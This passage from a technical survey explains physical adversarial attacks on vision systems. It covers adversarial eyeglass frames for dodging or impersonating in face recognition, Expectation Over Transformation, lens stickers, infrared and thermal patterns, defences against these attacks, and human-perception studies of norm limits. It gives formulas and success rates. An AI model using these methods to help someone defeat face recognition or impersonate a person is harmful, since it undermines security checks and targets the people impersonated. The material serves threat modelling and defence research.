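| Plain white: 1, 1 / 1, 1 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Black-and-white checkerboard: 0, 1 / 1, 0 | 3.41 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

The grey stripes and the grey checkerboard contain the same four pixels in different arrangements. The white patch is perfectly smooth, but this printer can't print it.

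Both terms are penalties, so the search will keep a hard edge or an unprintable colour if that lowers the loss by more than it adds to the penalty, but it can never change a pixel outside the mask. The non-printability score is also hard to interpret as a distance. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel at distance 0.5 from each of 30 printable colours would score 0.5³⁰, about one billionth, so the size of the penalty depends heavily on how many colours the researcher keeps in P.

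Printers also get printable colours wrong, so avoiding unprintable ones is not enough. Sharif and colleagues recorded the colour that came out for each colour they requested. To print a particular colour, they then requested the one whose printed result was closest to it. For example, if a request for 0.5 printed as 0.4 and a request for 0.6 printed as 0.5, they would request 0.6 to get 0.5.

### Colour, pose and light in the 2019 version

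In their 2019 paper, Sharif and colleagues replaced the smoothness and printability penalties with a neural network trained to generate realistic frames. They treated the printer, the wearer's pose and the light separately.

Sharif and colleagues printed an image containing all 2²⁴ colours that a standard image file can hold, photographed it, and computed the convex hull of the colours in the photograph, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. They then moved each colour in their collection of real eyeglass designs to the nearest colour inside this region, so that the generator would learn from printable examples. This constrained the generator only indirectly, and it still produced some frames with many nearly black or nearly white pixels, which printing did not reproduce accurately. They give this as the main reason some impersonations failed. When one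 failed, they tried another target.

For pose, they 3D-printed a pair of frames with green dots at known positions, and each attacker wore these while posing for about 45 photographs. The dots show exactly where the frames sit in each photograph and at what angle. With this information, the computer can stretch and tilt a flat pattern as perspective would, and then check whether the network errs. If θₓ is the alignment for photograph x and G(z) is a pattern from the generator, the network sees

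x + θₓ(G(z)),

with the plus sign again standing for replacement under the mask. The 2016 version had only guessed at the movement of the frames with small random shifts. The attackers moved their heads up and down, left and right and in a circle, covering on average 13 degrees vertically, 17 degrees horizontally and 4 degrees of sideways tilt. This is similar to the average difference between two random photographs in PubFig, a collection of pictures of celebrities.

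The colours a camera records from a print change with the light. Sharif and colleagues measured this change and fitted third-degree polynomials that convert the frames' colours under a baseline light to those under a brighter or dimmer one. Before placing the frames on a photograph digitally, the computer converts their colours to match the photograph's lighting. The tests used a lamp at 45 degrees to the wearer and five levels of brightness, from about that of a dim corridor to that of a bright shop. One wearer also tried frames designed without the polynomials, and his average success at dodging the four networks was 40%, compared with 88% for frames designed with them. The drop is large, but it comes from one person, and the p-value of 0.06 is just above the usual threshold. The wearers also kept their heads still while the light changed, so the trials did not test both kinds of change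 together.

Sharif and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all their physical trials to see which conditions affected success. Brightness had no significant effect when the frames were designed to account for it. Frames with the worst non-printability score had about a third of the odds of success of frames with the best score. Against VGG networks, each degree that the head turned up, down, left or right multiplied the odds by 0.94, so a wearer who succeeds 90% of the time when facing the camera would succeed about 83% of the time at ten degrees. Against OpenFace, a smaller design, turning the head up or down raised the odds by about 12% per degree, while each degree of sideways tilt nearly halved them. An attacker who doesn't know which network is in use therefore can't know which pose is best.

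### Optimising over random transformations

In the 2016 objective, the variation comes mostly from photographs that the wearer took. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues simulate it instead in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). Earlier tests by Luo, Lu and other researchers had found that ordinary adversarial examples often stop working after minor changes in angle or light, which suggested that real-world systems might be safe. Athalye and colleagues responded by including those changes in the search, a method they call Expectation Over Transformation.

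The attacker writes down a distribution T of transformations, such as rotations, shifts and changes of brightness, and looks for an input x′ that maximises

E[log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂], where E is the average over transformations t drawn from T.

P(y | t(x′)) is the probability that the network gives to the target label y after the transformation t. The other part of the objective, weighted by λ, measures how different the altered object x′ looks from the original x after the same transformation. It uses the LAB colour space, in which distances roughly match the differences that people see. Averaging over infinitely many transformations is impossible, so each step draws a new random sample of them and uses it to calculate the direction in which to change x′.

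The logarithm heavily penalizes a low probability in any one condition. Suppose T contains only a front view and a side view. One pattern gives the target a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.01 from the side, and another gives it 0.4 from both. The uneven pattern has the higher average probability, 0.5 against 0.4. But its average logarithm is about −2.31, against −0.92 for the even pattern, so the search selects the even one.

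In this method, T represents the attacker's lack of control over the camera and the light. For flat images, Athalye and colleagues chose changes of scale, rotation, position and brightness, plus random noise. They altered 1,000 photographs, each toward a random wrong label, and tested each on 1,000 new random transformations. On average, the network gave the target label 96.4% of the time. For solid objects, x is the colouring of the surface, and t is a computer rendering of the object from a random angle and distance and in random light. The average success rate was 83.4% over 200 combinations of a simulated object and a target label, though a minority of combinations did much worse.

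They then had two objects 3D-printed in colour. The printer's colours varied between prints, so they added colour errors to T, along with camera noise and further lighting changes. They photographed each object 100 times from many viewpoints.

| Object and target | Labelled as the target | Another wrong label | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turtle, to be taken for a rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
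| Baseball, to be taken for an espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The network labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time, so the printing itself did not cause these errors. Two objects are a small sample, but they are enough to show that a change of viewpoint does not reliably defeat such attacks.

A wider distribution of transformations, T, requires a larger perturbation. Athalye and colleagues note that surviving rotations of up to 30 degrees takes a smaller change than surviving rotation, shifting and rescaling together. The average change per pixel was about a hundred times larger in their tests on solid objects than in their tests on flat images, though the pictures also differed in other ways. They concede that nobody can write down the true distribution without modelling all of the physics, so the attacker always works with an approximation. If T omits something, such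 as rain on the lens, there is no mathematical reason to expect the attack to survive it.

### A checklist of physical channels

The table lists the main ways, besides wearing something, that an attacker can reach a model through its sensor. For each, a threat model should state what access the attacker has and which conditions the attacker does not control.

| What the attacker changes | Access the attacker needs | What the attack must survive |
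| --- | --- | --- |
| The object's surface, as with stickers on a road sign or a specially coloured turtle | Touching the object or manufacturing it | Viewing angle, distance, light, printing errors, camera noise |
| Something worn, such as eyeglass frames | Control over one's own appearance | Head pose, expression, slipping frames, light, printing errors |
| Something beside the object, such as a printed patch | Putting an item in the camera's view | Its position, size and angle in the picture; different objects and backgrounds |
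| The lens | Touching the camera | Every object, angle and distance that the camera records, through heavy blur |
| Light cast on the object | A light source close enough to the object, and a camera that registers its light | Movement of the object, other light in the scene |
| Heat or heat radiation, for infrared cameras | Control of a surface that the person wears or carries | Air temperature, spreading heat, low image resolution, changing backgrounds |

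For worn items, researchers have kept the 2016 approach and changed the details. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to prevent face recognition, treats the eyeglass attack as the founding example and lists hats, face masks and 3D models of the whole face among its successors. One successor, Physical AX, applies the total variation penalty only after a delay, which helps the search converge. It also combines a visible patch with imperceptible noise over the full face. The noise would be hard to use in front of a camera, because printing and scanning errors obscure such faint changes.

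A sticker on the lens requires a very different attacker. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, put a nearly transparent sheet with coloured dots over the lens and leave the objects alone. The same dots then appear in every picture, so one pattern has to work for all pictures of, for example, a keyboard. The optics are a severe limit. A small opaque dot on the lens comes out as a small, translucent, blurry spot in the image, and the fine patterns of most adversarial examples are impossible. Li and colleagues describe the effect of one dot on a pixel x as a blend:

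new pixel = (1 − α) · x + α · γ, with α = α_max · exp(−d^β).

Here γ is the colour of the dot, d is the squared distance from its centre divided by the square of its radius, α_max is the opacity at the centre and β sets how sharply the dot fades. If α_max is 0.3, β is 1 and a dot with a brightness of 0.2 falls on pixels with a brightness of 0.8, the pixel at the centre becomes 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. One radius away, α has fallen to 0.11 and the pixel becomes about 0.73.

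Most settings of this formula describe spots that nobody can make. Li and colleagues therefore worked in the opposite order from the eyeglass attack. They printed 50 real dots, photographed a scene with and without each one, and fitted the formula to the results. They then fixed the opacity, size and fading at the measured values and let the search choose only the positions and colours of up to ten dots, with the colours taken from a list of ten. This made a penalty like the non-printability score unnecessary, because the search was limited to colours and shapes they had already produced. In video of real objects, the camera's classifier gave the chosen wrong label about half the time over five pairs of classes (49.6% in the abstract, 52% in the introduction), and its accuracy fell to 27%.

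An attacker who can touch a camera could more easily cover it or unplug it. Dots have an advantage only if the attacker wants the camera to seem to work normally or wants one particular wrong label, so the entry for the goal has to include that aim.

An attacker can use light to change how a face appears to a camera. *Invisible Mask* (2018) describes a small wearable device that casts infrared light on the wearer's face, which many cameras register but people cannot see. In over 70% of cases in a study on a large set of photographs, the researchers found a light pattern that the device could produce. That figure measures how often they found a feasible pattern, so it isn't comparable to a success rate at a real entrance. The same device can be used for different targets, whereas a printed frame works for only one. Earlier infrared glasses by Yamada and colleagues only added noise to the camera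 image to prevent it from detecting a face. Neither method works if the camera has a filter that blocks infrared light.

A thermal camera records the radiation that objects emit, so ordinary printed colours are of little use against it. That radiation depends on an object's temperature and its emissivity, which is how strongly the surface radiates at a given temperature. Chen and colleagues review attempts to control each. Researchers have used small light bulbs and heating films to make warm patterns, but the heat spreads and blurs the edges, the air carries it away and the batteries run down. Low-emissivity materials keep edges sharp, but each spot can take only two or three values, whereas a printed pixel can take millions of colours. Thermal cameras also have low resolution, so fine stripes merge at a distance. The background matters too, since a pattern that blends into a street may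 stand out among trees.

To handle changing backgrounds, Chen and colleagues use a patch of 24 cells whose emissivity can be switched electrically. They report that fixed patterns hid people from a detector 76.55% of the time on average in physical tests, and that switching between patterns raised this to as much as 91.55%. They also use a form of Expectation Over Transformation to account for changes in angle and distance. Each cell can only be on or off, which makes the search for a pattern harder because cell values can't be adjusted in small steps.

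### How the choice of constraint shapes a defence

A defender who trains a network on attacked images must choose which attacks to include. Most research on defences used norm-bounded perturbations. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) tested whether training on these perturbations also helps against attacks that use glasses or put stickers on stop signs.

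The study tested two leading defences. Adversarial training alters each training image within a norm limit to fool the network, then trains the network to label the altered image correctly. In randomised smoothing, the network labels many copies of an image with random noise added, and the most common label becomes the output. The face-recognition network distinguished ten people, and the attacker used eyeglass frames of the same shape and size as in 2016 to dodge it.

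The adversarially trained network that did best against the glasses was trained on changes of up to 8 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. It recognised fewer than 40% of faces under strong attacks and fewer than 70% of unaltered faces, while the undefended network recognised 98.9% of unaltered faces. Randomised smoothing did worse, with less than 20% correct even under fairly weak attacks and close to zero under strong ones. On stop signs, smoothing did better than adversarial training. It kept slightly more than 60% correct, while the best adversarially trained network kept less than 50%.

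Wu and colleagues confirmed that the defences worked against the kind of attack used in training. When the attacker could change every pixel by up to 8, the undefended face network got nothing right, while one trained in stages on growing perturbations still got 73.6% right. The glasses are a different kind of attack. As a rough comparison, suppose that one attacker changes all 150,500 colour values of a face image by 8, while a wearer of printed frames changes 9,800 of them by 100.

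| | Every value changes by 8 | Values under the frames change by 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of values that change | 150,500 | 9,800 |
| L2 | about 3,100 | about 9,900 |
| L-infinity | 8 | 100 |

A limit of 8 on each pixel value excludes the glasses. Raising the limit to 100 would include them, but it would also let the attacker repaint the whole face, and no useful network can withstand that. Wu and colleagues could not get ordinary adversarial training to make progress even at a limit of 16.

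The rectangular occlusion attack limits the attacker to one rectangle of fixed size, which can go anywhere in the image and contain any pattern. The constraint is based on the little that glasses and stickers have in common, which is that each covers part of the picture and the attacker must keep that part small to avoid suspicion. To find a damaging rectangle quickly, the attack first moves a plain grey one around the image to find where it does the most harm, then computes the pattern inside it. The defence is adversarial training on images with these rectangles. For faces, the rectangles covered about 10% of the picture, and none was shaped like a pair of glasses.

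This training made the face network far more robust to the glasses than either of the older defences. On stop signs, the defended network was right more than 90% of the time under strong sticker attacks, or about 85% with a faster way of choosing the rectangle's position. It still recognised every unaltered stop sign, and its accuracy on all traffic signs was about 95%, compared with 98.7% for an undefended network. The defence also worked on faces when an adversarial patch covered 20% of the image. The rectangle's shape, which the defender has to choose before seeing the attack, hardly mattered for faces, but for stop signs a square worked much better than a long rectangle.

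Wu and colleagues simulated all of these attacks digitally. They argue that their figures are a lower bound on robustness, because a real attacker also has to cope with printing, angles and light. This is reasonable for the constraints, since their simulated wearer could set each pixel under the frames exactly. But a better search within the same constraints might still find patterns that work, as one did against the defence of Kannan and colleagues. The rectangle also represents only attackers who cover one small area. Wu and colleagues did not test attacks that spread more widely, such as faint spots from a sticker on the lens or infrared light across a whole face.

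*FACESEC* (2021), a later evaluation, tested five face-recognition systems and the leading defence against physically realisable attacks. It varied whether the attacker changes pixels or wears accessories, what the attacker knows, whether the goal is dodging or impersonation, and whether the attacker designs the change for one picture or for many. In black-box attacks, knowing the network's architecture helped the attacker much more than knowing its training data. Learning which product the operator bought would therefore help a stranger at the checkpoint more than obtaining the photographs used to train it.

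## What the changed input may look like

At the staffed checkpoint, the guard must take the wearer of the printed frames for an ordinary person in glasses. A mask limits which pixels the wearer can change, but not how the frames look. A threat model therefore needs a separate requirement for appearance, and three of the five action spaces include one. The glasses can't be an indistinguishable perturbation, because anyone who saw the wearer with and without them would notice the difference. They are a content-preserving perturbation if people still recognise the wearer, and a non-suspicious input if a guard who has never seen the wearer before takes them for ordinary glasses.

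The right limit on how the input may change depends on what the observer can compare and what the attacker needs to preserve. Most researchers instead limit the Lp norm of the change. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used such norms in their attacks. Of those 27, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, half used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification.

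### Testing the norm as a measure of similarity

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two pictures to look similar. If they are right, a norm limit can exclude pictures that look the same as the original and admit pictures that look different.

A changed picture can look the same to a person without being a small distance from the original. Suppose a picture of 32 by 32 pixels has black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, and the attacker moves the whole pattern one pixel to the right. Every black pixel becomes white and every white pixel black, but a person would still see the same stripes. All 3,072 colour values change by 1, so L0 is 3,072, L2 is √3072 ≈ 55.4 and L-infinity is 1, which are the largest distances possible for a picture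 of this size.

The same thing happens with photographs, though less extremely. Engstrom and colleagues shifted and rotated small photographs slightly, and a network mistook a dog for a cat and a horse for a truck. In both cases at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, the L2 distance was at least 15.83 and the L-infinity distance was at least 0.87. An attacker limited to small-norm changes could not use these pictures, and defences designed for such changes fail against them.

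To test sufficiency, Sharif and colleagues ran three online experiments, one for each of the three common norms, with 399 participants in total. They showed the original and altered versions of pictures to different people and asked each person to choose the best of ten labels. If the two groups disagree about what a picture shows, the versions must look different. They didn't ask people how similar two pictures were because pictures can be similar in many ways.

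Each participant labelled 25 pictures that were unaltered, altered to fool only a network, or altered to fool both a network and people. Both kinds of alteration had about the same norm. For L0, a member of the team edited 75 handwritten digits in a photo editor with feedback from the network, changing 4.48% of the pixels on average, or about 35 out of 784. A standard attack changed 4.90%. For the other two norms, the researchers altered small colour photographs with a computer search that raised or lowered the structural similarity index (SSIM), a score that compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two pictures and equals 1 when they are identical.

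| Norm and size of the change | Correct labels, unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L0, just under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

People who saw the hand-edited digits were almost always wrong, and their confidence averaged 4.19 on a scale from 1 to 5.

These results show what a norm limit permits, not that ordinary attacks produce pictures that people misread. For L0 and L2, the ordinary attacks had no significant effect on people's accuracy. The L2 limit of 6 was also generous, since it lets all 3,072 values change by about 0.11 each. Sharif and colleagues chose it themselves because they had found no accepted upper bound in the literature, and they took people's accuracy on the ordinary attack as support. They concede that a lower limit might exclude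 every picture that fools people, but it might also prevent attacks from fooling the network.

Checking whether people still give a changed picture its original label is also a coarse test, because someone who can tell that a blotchy picture shows a frog may notice that something is wrong with it.

### The point at which people notice

Sen and colleagues measured much smaller differences. Participants looked at a 299-by-299-pixel photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat. They pressed the right arrow key to make a change to the picture one step stronger, and the left arrow key to undo a step. They submitted the picture once it looked just noticeably different from the original.

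Sen and colleagues applied ten patterns of change to each photograph. Two followed the directions of standard attacks, and the other eight moved a chosen set of colour values by the same amount. In four additional trials, the picture suddenly became very noisy at step 20. The researchers excluded anyone who missed this point by more than two steps in any of these trials, which left 42 of the 68 participants.

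The eight uniform patterns make it possible to test every Lp norm at once. If a pattern changes s colour values by an amount a each, the norm of the change is

a · s^(1/p).

If two patterns have the same s, their Lp norms are equal exactly when their amounts a are equal, whatever p is, so people who judged by an Lp norm would notice both patterns at the same a. One pattern on the cat changed 288 red values scattered over the picture, and the median participant noticed it at an amount of 62. Another changed 288 red values around the cat's eyes, and the median participant noticed it at 37. No choice of p can account for this difference, which Sen and colleagues had expected because people tend to look at the eyes.

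In the panda picture, a change to the 30,603 values in a central square became noticeable at a median amount of 6, while a change to all 268,203 values became noticeable at 9.5. For the same amount, a change to the whole picture is at least as large under any Lp norm as a change to the square. If those norms tracked what people notice, the whole-picture change should have become noticeable at the same amount as the square or a smaller one. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black-and-white animal.

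They also tested three measures outside the Lp family: SSIM; the distance between a neural network's internal descriptions of the two pictures; and earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one picture's distribution of pixel values into the other's. A measure that matched human judgement would give roughly the same value for all the just noticeable pictures, and none of these did. The L3 norm, which hardly anyone uses, came closest, but it still varied considerably. Three photographs are weak evidence for switching to L3, but one clear counterexample is enough to reject a measure meant to work for every picture.

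Sharif and colleagues had already found that SSIM can be low for images that look alike and high for images that don't. The horse that Engstrom and colleagues had moved slightly had an SSIM of only 0.36 with its original. When Sharif and colleagues swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig, the swapped portrait had an SSIM of 0.95 with the original. The original with added noise scored 0.87, so by this measure a different person's face was closer to the original than the same face with some noise. Combining measures doesn't necessarily help. Requiring a picture to pass both a norm test and an SSIM test still rejects the horse, while requiring it to pass only one accepts the swapped face.

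Participants in Sen and colleagues' experiment knew that the picture was changing and could go back to the original at any time. Their results therefore apply when the changed input must look the same as the original. Someone who sees only the altered picture might miss changes far above these thresholds.

### When the content changes and the label doesn't

Researchers who give a changed input the same label as the original assume that the norm limit keeps the content the same. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) looked for changes within the limit that alter the content.

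They call the results invariance-based adversarial examples. The attacker changes a picture so that a person would give it a different label but the model's label stays the same, which is the reverse of the usual attack. The simplest case is a model that labels every picture "8". No perturbation can change its output, so it is perfectly robust by the usual test, but it is wrong about every other digit. A less trivial case is a model that first turns each pixel black or white, depending on whether its brightness is above 0.5. Small changes rarely affect it, but an attacker can add grey strokes of brightness 0.4 that turn a 1 into a 4 for any human reader, and the model's first step removes them.

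The attack on handwritten digits needs no access to the model. To alter an 8 under the L0 norm, it searches the training images for the closest digit with another label, such as a 3. It may rotate each candidate by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to six pixels, and slant or resize it. It then groups the differing pixels into clusters and copies only the clusters that seem necessary to make the 8 look like a 3. On average this changed 25.9 of the 784 pixels. Under the L-infinity norm, the attack moves each pixel toward the new digit by at most 0.3, the limit Madry and colleagues used for their digit defence.

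Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. Their most common answer differed from the original label for 55% of the L0 examples and 21% of the L-infinity examples. If a label counts as changed only when at least 70% of people agree on the new digit, the figures fall to 48% and 14%. Every participant labelled 98 of the 100 unaltered digits correctly.

The researchers then tested several models on the altered digits that people now labelled differently. On the L-infinity examples, the models kept the old label every time except once, when one model answered correctly. On the L0 examples, an undefended model agreed with people 54% of the time, while a model with a defence designed for L0 changes agreed only 38% of the time.

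Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that training a model to resist norm-bounded changes makes it more vulnerable to invariance-based ones. Their figures support this only in part. The undefended model did as badly as the defended ones on the L-infinity examples. On the L0 examples, one defended model reached 58% agreement, four points higher than the undefended model, a difference of about two images.

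Whether or not that conclusion holds, if an altered 8 now looks like a 3 and the model outputs "3", a test that reuses the old label counts the correct answer as an error. Goodfellow wanted ε to be as large as possible without changing what the picture shows, and for some digits 0.3 is already too large. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, so there may be no single limit that works for all the data.

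They also give an example with a photograph of a tennis ball and a strawberry. One altered copy looks identical to the original and has an L2 distance of 24.3 from it. Another copy, with the tennis ball removed, has a distance of 23.2, so any L2 limit that permits the invisible change also permits removing the ball.

### Learning what ordinary frames look like

Even a perfect measure of similarity would be of little use for the printed glasses, because the guard at the checkpoint has no original to compare them with. The frames have to look ordinary, which is hard to express as a formula. Sharif and colleagues tried several rules before their 2019 paper. They gradually adjusted some colour channels of plain frames while holding others fixed, and they used an evolutionary algorithm to produce symmetric or repetitive patterns. These attempts failed completely or had limited success, both at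 fooling the network and at looking inconspicuous. Symmetry was a poor rule anyway, since real frames aren't always symmetric.

They then replaced the rules with examples. Their 430 web search queries for eyeglasses returned 26,520 images, some of which showed cups, vases or company logos. A classifier kept the 8,340 that showed unworn glasses on a white background. The researchers transferred the colours and textures of each pair onto one fixed frame shape. This process has a random element, so they ran it twice for each image, which gave 16,680 training images.

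An adversarial generative net, or AGN, uses these images together with three neural networks. The generator G produces pictures of frames. The discriminator D estimates whether a picture comes from the collection of real designs. The third network, F, is the face-recognition network under attack, and it stays fixed throughout. Training goes as follows:

1. The computer draws lists of 25 random numbers between −1 and 1. The generator turns each list z into a picture of frames, G(z), which is 64 by 176 pixels.
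2. On even-numbered steps, the computer updates the discriminator so that its output is high for real designs and low for generated ones. Formally, it increases Σ log D(x) + Σ log(1 − D(G(z))), where x stands for the real designs.
3. On odd-numbered steps, the computer places the generated frames on photographs of the attacker and runs F on them. If F makes the error the attacker wants, training stops.
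4. If it doesn't, the computer works out which change to the frames would raise the discriminator's output and which change would do most to fool F. It mixes the two and updates the generator accordingly.

For dodging, the score for how well the frames fool F is the total probability F gives to everyone else minus the probability it gives to the wearer. The probabilities add up to 1, so if the wearer's probability is q, the score is (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q. It rises from −1 when q = 1 to 1 when q = 0. For impersonation, the score is 2q − 1, where q is now the probability of the chosen target.

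Before mixing the two changes, the computer scales them to the same length, because otherwise the larger one would dominate. The mixture is then

κ · (change toward realism) + (1 − κ) · (change toward fooling F).

Sharif and colleagues set κ to 0.25 after trying a range of values. Suppose that realism calls for making one pixel darker by 0.04, and fooling F calls for making it brighter by 0.04. The mixed change is 0.25 × (−0.04) + 0.75 × 0.04 = +0.02, so the pixel becomes brighter, but by half as much as it would if only F mattered. (The general formula in the paper attaches κ to the fooling term instead, but the algorithm and its explanation use the version above.)

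The researchers had trained the generator and discriminator without F for 200 passes through the collection, so each attack started from a generator that produced realistic frames. They stopped an attack after one pass even if it hadn't succeeded, because longer runs produced conspicuous frames despite the discriminator. The realism of the results therefore seems to depend on starting from realistic frames and stopping early, as well as on the discriminator.

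### The generator against a norm limit

Sharif and colleagues compared the generator with attacks that start from plain frames and change their colours directly. In these digital tests, a computer placed the frames on photographs. A dodging attempt succeeded if the network classified the wearer as someone else and gave the wearer's true identity a probability below 0.01. An impersonation succeeded if the target's probability exceeded 0.92. The generator succeeded in every dodging attempt against all four networks, while the attack limited to changes of 0.12 had a success rate of at most 85% against any of them. The table gives the success rates for impersonation.

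| Network and number of people it recognises | Generator | Change of at most 0.12 | Change of at most 0.47 | No limit on the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG, 10 | 100% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG, 143 | 88% | 3% | 82% | 98% |
| OpenFace, 10 | 100% | 13% | 87% | 100% |
| OpenFace, 143 | 90% | 11% | 78% | 88% |

The attacks on plain frames were easier because they only had to fool the network and could ignore smoothness and printable colours. The generator did about ten points worse against the larger VGG network when its output had to look realistic than when it had no limit at all. The realism requirement made no clear difference against the other networks.

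A limit of 0.12 on how far an eyeglass frame's design can be from a plain one excludes the wrong designs. It rules out tortoiseshell, which many shops sell but which is far from any single colour, and easily allows a faint blotch in an odd colour. Loosening the limit to 0.47 doesn't solve this, since people later judged those frames no more realistic than the ones made without any limit.

Ordinary eyeglass frames sometimes cause these networks to misidentify people. When the researchers put harmless generated frames on test photographs, the larger VGG network misidentified the person about 27% of the time, possibly because some people had no training photographs with glasses. Before the attacks, the researchers added such frames to the training photographs of all four networks, after which harmless frames caused errors between 3% and 22% of the time, depending on the network. These later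 error rates are the proper baseline for the generator's 100% success at dodging.

Adding further objectives made the frames look less ordinary. Sharif and colleagues trained a detector to recognise attacked images, and it made no mistakes on the first attacks they tested. When they trained the generator to fool both the detector and the face network, dodging still always worked and impersonation worked at least 90% of the time, but the frames became more conspicuous. They also looked for frames that many people could use, but a generator trained on a large group began to produce patterns unlike real glasses. They therefore divided the group into clusters of ten similar people and trained one generator for each cluster. Ten frames made using training photographs of 100 people were enough for over 90% of the remaining people to dodge the larger networks.

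The method doesn't need an original image, and without one a norm limit has no meaning because there is nothing to measure the change from. In a test on handwritten digits, the researchers generated 600,000 digits from random numbers, and a network with 99.48% accuracy on ordinary digits misread 8.34% of them. Of the misread digits, they kept the tenth that seemed most readable, 5,004 in all. They judged readability automatically, using the discriminator and the probability that the attacked network gave to the correct digit, so the result depends on how well those scores agree with human readers.

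### What the examples leave out

The discriminator measures only how closely a pattern resembles the designs in the collection. Sharif and colleagues removed pictures of people wearing glasses because those pictures would have made training harder. The collection therefore contains no information about who wears which frames, or where. A loud pattern may closely resemble one from a fashion catalogue and still look strange on someone in a security guard's uniform. It might look even stranger on someone impersonating an employee whose colleagues know which glasses that employee usually wears.

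The comparison also left out the shape of the frames, since every training image had the same outline. In a separate test, three of six new shapes worked about as well against the networks as the original, and Sharif and colleagues suggest that a variety of shapes might help attackers look inconspicuous. The comparison left out the material too, because the discriminator worked on flat digital patterns, while a guard would see glossy paper on a plastic frame.

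An attacker could partly fix this by choosing better examples, such as photographs of the glasses that people at the site wear. A threat model that uses a learned constraint should therefore name the reference set and explain why an observer in the scenario would expect to see objects like those in the set.

### Reporting success and visibility together

An attack's success rate means little without a description of how the changed inputs look. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, repeats the usual view that fooling the model and hiding the change often conflict, because stronger perturbations fool models more often but are easier to see. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* that part of this conflict comes from testing every attack at the same norm limit.

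The attacks were computed on one network and tested on that network and seven others, using 1,000 images. The table shows three of the attacks when each pixel value may change by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. LPIPS compares an image with its original, NIQE scores an image by itself, and FID compares the whole set of attacked images with a set of ordinary ones. Lower values are better for all three measures.

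| Attack | Success rate | LPIPS | NIQE | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 32.0% | 0.155 | 8.29 | 40.9 |
| MI-FGSM | 42.9% | 0.289 | 13.08 | 59.9 |
| OPS | 96.1% | 0.293 | 6.75 | 143.2 |

PGD produces much cleaner images than OPS as measured by LPIPS, but it succeeds only 32% of the time. OPS can reach the same success rate with a far smaller change, and its images then score better than PGD's. Dai and colleagues therefore vary the limit on the change from 2 to 32 and plot each attack's success rate against an image measure, so that readers can compare attacks at the same success rate or the same visibility.

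The ranking also depends on the measure. OPS scores better than PGD on NIQE even at the same limit, but worse on LPIPS and FID. LPIPS is relevant if the observer has the original, while NIQE is closer to requiring that a picture look ordinary on its own. Someone who reports only one of these measures has in effect chosen a requirement without saying so.

Dai and colleagues also modified each attack to discourage changing many pixels by the maximum allowed amount at once. For MI-FGSM, this cut LPIPS from 0.289 to 0.198 and slightly raised the success rate. The largest change to any pixel generally stayed at the limit, so the L-infinity norm doesn't reflect the improvement.

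They warn that image measures are not the same as human judgement and call studies with people the natural next step. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people evaluate attacks that have no norm limit, supports this warning. The attack that people found easiest to notice received the best image-quality scores from the automatic measures. TOPIQ, one of the better of the 15 measures that compare a picture with its original, rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with people's ratings, and for three attacks the correlation was close to zero. Dai and colleagues include TOPIQ among the nine measures they report. The correlation might be higher for their attacks, which have a norm limit, but they didn't test this.

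Some recent work includes human ratings. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) reports a study in which participants saw each image for two seconds and rated its visible flaws from 1 to 5. A quarter of the images were unaltered, to provide a baseline for the ratings of the attacked ones.

Dai and colleagues tested only digital changes, so it is unknown whether their curves would keep the same order after printing and photographing. For the printed glasses, κ could replace the norm limit, since lowering it gives more weight to fooling the network and less to realism. Sharif and colleagues reported results only for κ = 0.25, which gives one point on the curve. Their tests don't show how much less often the attack would succeed with more ordinary-looking frames, or how much more often it would succeed with less realistic ones, which a wearer could use at an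 entrance where nobody is looking closely.

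## Who is watching and what counts as noticing

How ordinary the printed frames have to look depends on who sees them. Gilmer and colleagues point out that whether people can tell an altered picture from its original depends partly on how much time they have and whether they want to find a difference. A threat model should therefore describe the observer as carefully as the attacker. It should state the observer's role, when and for how long they look, whether they can compare what they see with the starting point, any training they have, and what they can do after noticing something. The table gives typical answers for five roles.

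| Observer | When and how long they look | What they can compare | What they can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guard at an entrance | A few seconds, before the person enters | The person's face, perhaps with a stored photograph | Ask the person to take off the glasses, or refuse entry |
| Passer-by | A glance, at any time | Usually nothing | Tell someone, if they know whom to tell |
| Viewer who wants the content, such as a pirated boxing match | The whole broadcast | Other broadcasts they remember | Report it, but they don't want to |
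| Reviewer after the event | As long as they like, at a saved picture | Official records | Reverse a decision or penalise the attacker |
| Automated detector | A fraction of a second, at every image | Only the examples it learned from | Raise an alarm or block the input |

What an observer notices depends heavily on how long they look. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), people answered counting questions about altered pictures of animals. They were right 50% of the time when a picture appeared for 0.2 seconds and 93.75% of the time with longer looks of up to two seconds. A guard who glances at a face is therefore a different observer from one who studies it for two seconds.

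### Two checkpoints and a licence plate

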